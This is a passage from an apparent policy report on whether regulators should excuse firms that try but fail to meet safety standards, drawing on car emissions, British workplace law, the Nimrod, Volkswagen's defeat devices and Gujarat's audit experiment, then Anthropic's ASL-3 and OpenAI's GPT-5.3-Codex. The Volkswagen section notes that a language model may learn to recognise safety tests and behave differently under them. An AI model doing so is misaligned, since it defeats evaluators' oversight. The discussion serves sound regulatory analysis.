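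Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only if he found that:

1. the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
2. the industry had made "all good faith efforts" to meet the limits;
3. the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
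4. neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

Good faith was therefore necessary but not sufficient. A company that had tried as hard as it could would still be refused unless it proved that the technology didn't exist. The fourth condition brought in scientists who did not work for the industry. The EPA also had to set interim limits for an excused company that year, as strict as available technology allowed, after considering the cost.

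Volvo and four American manufacturers applied in spring 1972. Henry Ford II had already warned that the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", as Time's *Environment* reported. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, rejected all five applications in May.

Ruckelshaus had little evidence. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met both limits, a Chrysler that had not been driven the full 50,000 miles and that passed only if the EPA ignored readings taken while the engine was malfunctioning. He relied on predictions instead. His staff multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor to estimate its emissions at 50,000. For Ford they used factors of about 0.8, which meant that the cars' emissions would fall with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would pass with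 the first factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail badly with the second, at 0.75. General Motors had no suitable car at all, so the EPA took one without a catalytic converter and calculated how it would perform with a converter tested mainly on Fords.

Four of the companies appealed, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. The court agreed with him that "available" technology could include technology that the companies would probably finish in time. But the companies had presented tests showing that they could not yet comply. The court held that an agency must show that its prediction method is reliable before overriding such tests, and that the EPA had not done so.

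The court reached this view partly because it thought wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued the opposite, since the agency could correct a wrong refusal later by relaxing the limits but could not undo a wrong suspension. The court thought a year's delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. A last-minute relaxation, however, would punish whichever company had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed just before production began, the government would probably lower the standard to what General Motors could achieve, and Ford would be left selling cars that cost more and drove worse. The court also admitted that the EPA would never really shut the industry down, since about one American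 job in seven depended on it.

Ruckelshaus held another two weeks of hearings and granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. His reasons appear in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). The technology had improved a great deal since his refusal. Six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, and three of them met the limits while two more came close. The EPA now made only predictions in which it had 95% confidence. On that basis, General Motors could meet the limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none.

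What worried Ruckelshaus most was mass production. The industry expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year and had no real experience of making or fitting catalytic converters in such numbers. A shortage of parts or a fault on the assembly line could halt production and put large numbers of people out of work. He therefore set a limit for California, about a tenth of the market, that would force manufacturers to fit converters there, and a looser one for the rest of the country:

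| Standard (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit that Congress set for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Even the looser interim limit was about half the 1974 one, so a manufacturer that received the suspension still had to improve.

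Ruckelshaus also had to decide whether each company had acted in good faith. He looked at how much it had spent and whether it had a coherent programme for meeting the deadline, and he made allowances for the smaller firms. Chrysler was the difficult case. It had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. Its own tests had shown that Engelhard's converters worked best, but it gave the contract to a rival supplier, mainly because the rival's converters were about $5 a car cheaper. Chrysler had never tested the rival's converters of that type on a car. Engelhard claimed that Chrysler was also punishing it for testifying at the EPA's first hearings that the technology worked.

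The EPA subpoenaed six volumes of documents and held two more days of hearings. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed technical progress to save money, but he could not establish whether it had retaliated against Engelhard. He concluded "with serious reservations" that Chrysler had met the good-faith condition. The deciding factor, he wrote, was that a finding of bad faith could force Chrysler to close in 1975, harming its employees, its suppliers and the public, so he would not make one without a very high degree of certainty.

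So the company with the worst record on effort passed the test because failing it would have been too damaging. If the only penalty for bad faith would ruin a company, a regulator will find good faith in almost any company. Companies could also pass the test when their whole industry lacked imagination. Honda had a new engine that easily met the 1975 limits, and Ruckelshaus thought the American companies could probably have built large numbers of cars that met them if they had started developing a similar engine in 1971. He called their slowness "disturbing and frustrating" but attributed it to conservatism and a lack of foresight, neither of which is bad faith.

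Time reported that the compromise had outraged both sides about equally, and that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it "capitulation to the domestic auto industry". White (1973) noted in *The auto pollution muddle* that all parties promptly condemned it. But the converters arrived on schedule in 1975 models, and the interim national limits were about 83% below the emissions of uncontrolled cars. According to a 1975 entry in the Congressional Record, the converters achieved most of the final goal.

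The final limits fared much worse. The D.C. Circuit had allowed the one-year suspension on the understanding that the 1976 deadline was absolute, and said that a limited exception would make it easier to enforce. But by 1977 the EPA and Congress had extended the deadline three times, to the 1978 model year, and Environmental Law Reporter noted that manufacturers would not meet that one either. Congress then delayed the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0.

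Some of the reasons for delay were new and respectable. The White House (1975) warned that tighter limits might substantially increase sulfuric acid emissions, and argued that they would make little difference to air quality before 1985. Other reasons were ones the industry had always given. Each extension also gave the industry more reason to expect another, which is a danger with any excuse that depends on the state of the technology.

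The EPA certified Chrysler's 1975 models before production, but later tested some of them, found that they exceeded emissions limits, and ordered a recall. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order (*Chrysler Corp. v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1980). Certification therefore did not protect a manufacturer from a recall, and a company excused from the original limit could still be held to the interim one.

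The case is good evidence that a standard nobody can yet meet may lead companies to develop technology that meets most of it, even if the regulator grants some extra time. It is weaker evidence that the extra time helped. Ruckelshaus described the industry's progress over the eleven months after his refusal as "impressive strides", and for most of those months the companies had no suspension and could not count on getting one, so the refusal may have done more than the suspension to produce that progress.

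Two of the arguments for leniency also apply poorly to AI. The court could treat wrongly suspending the limits as the smaller mistake because it meant one more year of slightly dirtier air. If wrongly excusing an AI developer might help someone kill thousands of people, the same reasoning favours refusing the excuse. And a carmaker that missed the limits could not have sold any new cars, so nobody believed the government would enforce them. An AI developer that has to hold back its next model can usually keep selling the current one. Refusing to excuse it does less harm, so the threat to refuse is more believable.

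### British workplace safety and the Nimrod

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts had already interpreted this phrase in cases about coal mines as a much stricter requirement than doing one's best.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband. A summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), explains that mine owners had an absolute duty to make such roadways secure and could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and must do so before any accident. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion"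 between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The widow won because the Coal Board had not shown that supporting the roadway would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk.

This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the earlier example, strong safeguards cost $20m more than moderate ones and prevented another $40m of expected harm. An economist would stop requiring them if the extra cost rose above $40m. Under *Edwards*, a developer would probably still have to install them at an extra cost of $50m. It would be excused only at some much higher figure, which the courts have never set.

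The employer's sincerity is irrelevant to this test, and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the 1974 Act, says the employer's ability to pay is irrelevant too. The Act also follows *Edwards* in placing the burden of proof on the employer, which has to prove in a prosecution that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

The European Commission nevertheless thought the clause was too lenient. A European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and lets countries limit employers' responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that this made employers liable for every other accident, whether or not they could reasonably have prevented it. In 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case (C-127/05). It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and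 that the Commission had failed to show that the British clause breached the directive. Nobody had asked the court to decide whether a qualified duty protects workers as well as an absolute one, and it did not do so.

Deaths of employees at work have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1974, according to the Health and Safety Executive. Some of the fall is because far fewer people now work in mines and heavy industry, and it is hard to say how much of the rest is due to one phrase in a statute. But the record makes it hard to argue that a duty with an effort defence must be ineffective.

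The Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, shows how the same idea can fail. The Ministry of Defence required risks to its aircraft to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard similar to the workplace test, and wanted a safety case to demonstrate this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared one between 2001 and 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

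*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The team that prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and saw their task as documenting that. They left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave their customer the impression that the job was complete. They listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but judged it very unlikely. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the danger and saved the aircraft.

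The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, one of which crashed in 2006, took years and cost a good deal of money, and a regulator that gave credit for either would have been satisfied. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that it had become a paperwork exercise. That finding applies most directly to duties that a firm discharges by writing a document, including the safety cases that AI developers now write. One crash can't show how often safety cases fail, and Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish them. He wanted them shorter and renamed "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

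The *Edwards* test would also be harder for an AI developer to apply than it was for mine owners, who could draw on centuries of experience of how often propped tunnels collapsed. Suppose a safeguard costs $30m and would eliminate the chance of a $10bn disaster. If the developer puts that chance at 1 in 1,000, the safeguard costs three times the harm it is expected to prevent, which may not be a gross disproportion. If the developer puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio is 3,000 and the developer is excused. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to refute either figure. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore helps only if the judge treats an unsupported estimate as failing to meet that burden.

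### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules in the early 1990s with a performance-based code. Outer walls had to keep out water well enough to prevent damage, and most structural frames had to last at least 50 years. Builders could choose how to meet these requirements.

The building code was strict in that it did not excuse a builder for trying hard. Approval of the plans was less strict. A rotten frame may take years to show, so a council or private certifier couldn't wait for the result and instead had to be satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that the building would comply. A reasonable belief that a wall would work was therefore accepted in place of proof, at least until the wall had stood for several winters.

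Houses with flat, plaster-like walls and little or no roof overhang were then in fashion. Builders often framed them in timber not treated against rot. Water got in through small cracks and could not get out, and thousands of houses decayed from the inside. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites PricewaterhouseCoopers' estimate of the financial liability, $11.3bn in New Zealand dollars. Other estimates from around 2010 ran as high as $33bn.

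Owners could often sue only the local council, because many developers had set up a company for a single project and wound it up afterwards, a clear example of Shavell's injurers who can't pay. Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames limits like these in tort law and insurance, and the weak feedback that came from leaving enforcement to local authorities. A council that saw several houses rot had no reliable way of warning other councils.

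Peter May, a political scientist, examined the affair in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). He argued that the new system had given builders flexibility without enough accountability for the results. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar shortfalls in the regulation of fire safety, food and nuclear power plants, and warned that they could let firms subtly capture the regulators that oversee them.

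Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the common conclusion that performance-based law was itself the failure. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the building controls, argues that the country changed its rules without developing the institutions they needed, and that returning to the traditional rules would stifle new methods. It instead recommends institutions that pool technical knowledge and can judge a new technology before anyone can accurately measure how it will perform in use. Regulators of frontier AI need similar institutions.

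Defenders of performance codes can point to Vancouver, where thousands of apartments leaked in the 1980s and 1990s under a building code that was still largely prescriptive. Evidently, bad detailing and wet weather can cause leaks under either kind of code. New Zealand changed its code, its inspectors and its timber at about the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of each change. A narrower, safer conclusion is that a duty to achieve a result does little when the result appears years after approval and the firm responsible may no longer exist.

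### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a diesel car in the United States, Volkswagen had to show that the car's nitrogen oxide emissions stayed under a numerical limit during a laboratory driving cycle. Good-faith effort did not excuse exceeding the limit. American law also banned "defeat devices", controls that make the emission system less effective in normal driving than in the test, with a narrow exception for purposes such as protecting the engine.

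From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Nearly 600,000 cars in the United States had such software, and about 11 million worldwide.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that the high readings came from technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it offered to fix them with a recall. Regulators let it try, in effect treating the company as one that had made an honest attempt and fallen short, and this gained it more than a year. The California regulator then tested the repaired cars and found that they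 were still far too dirty. Volkswagen had not admitted the truth in a year of cooperative discussion, but it did so in September 2015, after the regulators made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

*The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, compares the Volkswagen scandal with an episode in the 1990s, when most of the big makers of diesel truck engines passed the official test with engines that polluted much more during steady motorway driving. Seven of them settled with the government in 1998. The comparison makes Volkswagen look less like a single rogue company. A performance standard requires a firm only to pass the test, and Coglianese and Nash warn that firms under commercial pressure will find ways to pass it without serving its purpose, as the economics of proxies would predict.

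Volkswagen's engineers cheated, so the case is a poor guide to honest failure, but it shows how well a cheat can pass for an honest failure while the regulator depends on the company's own explanation. Somebody had to write the software that recognised the emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise a safety test without anyone intending it, so an AI developer acting in good faith could present a misleading result.

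### What the cases have in common

In all four industries, the legal treatment of effort mattered less than whether an outsider examined the firm's work closely. The effort defence in British workplace law is demanding because the employer must prove its case to a court. The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to meet a similar test, but the independent adviser didn't read it. Volkswagen had no effort defence and still avoided being caught for years, until a few researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road.

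Someone also had to be willing and able to impose the penalties. Ruckelshaus was unwilling to close Chrysler, and New Zealand's homeowners could not collect from companies that had been wound up. Volkswagen confessed after regulators threatened not to certify its next diesels, a penalty large enough to matter but small enough to be believable.

Most of these cases, however, are famous because something went wrong. There would have been no public inquiry if a safety case had led an engineer to move a fuel pipe and so prevented a fire, or if a regulator had quietly given an honest firm six more months and the firm had then met the standard. Checks were missing in the scandals, but they may also have been missing at plenty of firms where nothing happened. Case histories can show how an excuse turns into a loophole, but finding out how often this happens requires comparing firms that were inspected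 with similar firms that were not.

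## Measured effects of process rules, inspections and audits

Researchers have measured what firms do when a rule requires a plan, a promise or an audit report, and how much changes when an outsider checks the work. Their studies cover factories, workplaces and pollution auditors, and two relied on random assignment, but none directly tested a good-faith clause.

### When a planning rule should work

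Coglianese and Lazer favour process-based rules where firms differ and results are hard to measure, because firms know their own equipment better than an inspector does and can study the risks themselves. One of their examples is chemical accidents, where no laboratory test can show whether a plant handles its chemicals safely and serious accidents are rare. Frontier AI has the same features, and its models change every few months.

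The regulator then has to judge plans written by people who know more about the risks than it does. How far firms will exploit this depends on whether they gain from planning well. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways of using less. Firms must make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate the options, but they don't have to carry out their plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This may be because plants can save money by using less of the chemicals.

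A duty of effort would achieve less in food safety. An illness is hard to trace to a particular plant, so the plant gains too little from preventing it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in such cases, which they expect to be the most common, the regulator must make companies both plan and follow their plans. Misuse safeguards for AI are almost certainly such a case, because a developer that studies how its model could help someone build a weapon is unlikely to discover a way to save money.

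Enforcing a firm's safety plan without also enforcing the requirement to plan can discourage the firm from looking for hazards. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will reveal an improvement worth $1m to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a hazard that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2m on fixing. The study's expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing it. A developer under a strict duty to follow its own framework has a similar reason to leave inconvenient hazards out of it.

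### What firms did with planning rules

The first results of the American food-safety rules were contradictory. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department continuously kept inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Another agency inspected fish processors once a year. On about half of those visits the relevant production line wasn't running, so the inspector only read the paperwork.

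Yet salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Incomplete plans may have been much better than none, or something else may have made food safer at the same time. Nobody can tell which without a comparison group of similar plants that were not subject to the rules. The evidence from chemical plants is weaker still. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the federal planning rules dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

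*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare the 14 states that had planning rules like the one in Massachusetts with states that didn't. Plants under these rules reduced the pounds of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards.

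The main weakness of comparing states is that they did not adopt the rules at random. A state whose firms are already becoming cleaner may find such a law easier to pass. Massachusetts partly credited its law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions in the 1990s, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many New England states without a comparable programme also did better than the national average.

Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention plans, warns that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that measures its pollution properly for the first time may appear to pollute more than before. Bennear's result is therefore decent evidence that planning rules have some effect, but it can't show how much of the reported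 improvement was a real reduction in pollution.

Responses also vary between firms, which an average does not show. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms keep their promises to police themselves, using a sample of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Firms were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Firms with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

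The firms chose whether to make a promise, so the study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from differences between the firms. The finding about poor compliers is still useful, because a regulator deciding whom to trust only needs to predict behaviour. Promises were least reliable from the firms with the most to improve, and a firm's past record is probably better evidence of good faith than a new commitment. Short and Toffel think self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

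### What an inspection adds

Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. Injuries tend to fall afterwards even if the inspector does nothing, because a more normal year usually follows an unusually bad one.

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which removes this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 establishments the regulator had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. They looked at how each group changed over time, as a US Department of Labor review explains, so lasting differences between the groups should not affect the result.

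Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, or made firms more likely to close. A study of this size could miss a small loss to firms, but the findings weaken the argument that enforcement must be gentle because firms can't survive it.

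Each firm had a single plant, according to Harvard's summary for managers, so the result may not hold for large companies. A company with fifty plants might apply the lessons of one inspection to all of them, or ignore them because one plant hardly matters. The study also measures the effect of an inspection, not of any type of rule, so it supports checking what firms do both when the law requires a result and when it requires a procedure.

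### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments that lack inspectors often rely on private auditors, as Illinois's SB 315 does for frontier developers. Coglianese and Lazer warned that auditors have an incentive to please the clients who hire them, and an experiment in India has since measured how much harm this incentive can do.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimneys, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can close a plant that breaks the limits, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile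 plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Nobody involved trusted the audit reports. The regulator barely used them, and the industry sued to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

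1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
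4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without having warned the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found under both systems:

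| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when the readings were repeated, 59% were above it. Auditors most often reported figures just under the limit, which passed without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued.

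Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The change in reporting therefore can't be explained only by the reform attracting more honest auditors. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing audits, because it means a regulator can get better reports from its existing auditors without having to find unusually honest ones.

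About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues took their own pollution measurements at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was clear for water pollution but too small to distinguish from chance for air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of the overall effect, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

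The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the regulator's records suggest this is because it punished extreme violations far more often. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when a reading was more than 10 times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but gave plants just over the limit very little reason, because the regulator was already lenient with them without a good-faith defence.

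The experiment introduced the four changes as a package, so random assignment cannot show which of them caused the results. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors' reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the money mattered, but other things could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineering colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

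Parts of the Gujarat reform would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Dozens of audit firms competed for work in Gujarat, but few organisations can test a frontier model well, and only a dozen or so developers need testing. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. Paying auditors from a common fund and repeating some of their tests would be easier to copy, because neither requires a large market.

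### Procedures as proof of compliance

The auditors in Gujarat misled the regulator by inventing numbers. American courts hearing job discrimination cases sometimes relied on the wrong kind of evidence even though no one had lied to them.

Employers responded to anti-discrimination law by adopting grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These may prevent discrimination, but an employer can have all of them and still discriminate. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that such procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then in the courts. Judges came to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, so employers had in effect helped to define what counted as compliance.

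In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the presence of a procedure without asking whether it worked.

This does not prove that uncritical judges caused the employers' victories. A judge who finds the employee's case weak for other reasons may see no need to examine the employer's procedures closely. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle. The two articles use the same data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

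Still, a court deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care would face the same temptation. It could confirm that the developer has a safety committee, a testing programme and a published framework much more easily than it could determine whether the safeguards would stop a capable attacker. The employment cases are a good reason for a statute to direct courts, as SB 1047 would have done, to examine how good a developer's protocol is.

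### From common harms to rare ones

The studies disagree most about the effect of planning by itself. Bennear found that planning rules were associated with larger falls in toxic releases, while meat inspectors found that most plans were incomplete, and the employment studies found that courts accepted procedures without examining them. These findings are compatible if planning helps mainly where firms benefit from what they discover. For example, a factory saves money if it finds a way to waste less solvent, while an employer that finds discrimination in its promotions faces a legal problem.

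Studies agree more about the effects of checking. Random inspections reduced injuries in California, and repeated measurements made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The firms Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often under close surveillance. The Gujarat results also show that better information changes behaviour mainly where firms expect a penalty.

The studies all measure harms that are common enough to count, which limits what they can show about catastrophic risk. Suppose each of California's workplaces had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly explosion every year, and an inspection reduced that chance by 9%. The expected number of explosions in a year would be 0.37 among the 409 inspected workplaces and 0.41 among the 409 others. Most likely neither group would have any, and the researchers couldn't tell whether inspections prevented explosions. For the same reason, a record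 of AI releases without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the safety measures worked.

An inspection that prevents common injuries may do nothing to prevent rare disasters. A guard on a saw protects fingers but doesn't make a badly designed chemical tank any safer. Managers could mistake a fall in injuries for a sign that the whole plant had become safer. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reduced the number of ordinary harmful answers its model gives, which it can count every day, and assumed that the model had also become less useful to a skilled terrorist.

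Inspected workplaces in California saved on workers' compensation, but an AI developer gains little from preventing misuse. Attackers also look for gaps in safeguards, whereas pollution doesn't adapt to the equipment that controls it. A programme that works in a textile factory may therefore achieve much less against deliberate misuse.

The evidence on false reporting applies to AI better than the evidence on injuries or pollution, because researchers can find false reports without waiting for a disaster. The researchers in Gujarat did so by having colleges retake the auditors' measurements. A second team could similarly repeat the attacks on an AI model's safeguards, but a gap between the two teams' results could simply reflect their skill. A large gap in Gujarat was strong evidence of bad auditing because the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures.

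## What AI developers did when a standard was not met

Nobody has tested AI safety frameworks with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The evidence comes from a few episodes since 2025 in which a developer struggled to meet one of its own standards. Outsiders know about these episodes mainly from the developer or its accusers.

### How Anthropic reached ASL-3

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 because it had decided that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models was low. Its policy at the time required the safeguards in that case. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later led its rewriting, wrote in February 2026 that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic would have had no duty to build the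 safeguards.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to prevent misuse. Most of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to keep the classifiers running on Claude without making it too slow or expensive. Other teams dealt with customers whose innocent questions were blocked, decided who should be exempt, and worked with partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to put the same protections in place there. These teams had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous.

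For work like this, requiring a result has an advantage over requiring effort. Suppose the classifiers stop 999 attacks in 1,000 on Anthropic's own service, but a partner runs the model without them. Every team may have made a reasonable effort, yet an attacker can avoid the classifiers by using the partner's version. The whole company had to reach the goal, so the Responsible Scaling Officer had a reason to look for such gaps between departments.

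Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky recalls that when somebody wanted to change the classifiers, colleagues pointed out that they would have to justify the change in the next update. But he isn't sure that preventing this one kind of misuse deserved so much of the company's energy.

The security half of ASL-3 went less well, partly because employees disagreed about what it required. Some thought the model's weights had to be safe even from technically skilled staff with authorised access to them. Others thought the standard didn't require protection against such staff. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic couldn't realistically have met the stricter reading in the time it had. He thinks it probably met the looser one even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are so large, a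 thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit.

Anthropic adopted the looser reading in version 2.2 of the policy, in the same month that it activated the safeguards. That may have been a sensible correction, since a standard offers no protection if nobody can meet it in time. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the change clarified the standard or weakened it, because even the people doing the work hadn't agreed on what the old text meant.

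Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew people away from duller security work that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers similarly shift effort away from tasks their employer doesn't reward.

The next level, ASL-4, seemed to require protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without something like a pause in development, perhaps for years, so the urgency disappeared. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky felt heavy pressure to conclude that the models lacked the abilities that would trigger the requirement, though he doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions.

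Karnofsky concludes from this that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The carmakers of the 1970s are a partial counterexample, since they insisted that they could not meet their limits and then met most of them. But Congress had set those limits and no carmaker could repeal them, whereas Anthropic was always free to change its own standard and eventually did. An apparently impossible target may therefore push a company much harder when somebody else controls it. Karnofsky's account naturally favours the rewrite, which he led, but he also credits the old policy with the misuse safeguards.

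### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company launched with a High rating for cybersecurity, which OpenAI gives to models that could remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests: professional competition puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that it had to attack from start to finish. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack and respond. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but gave it anyway because the company could not rule out that the model had the required abilities.

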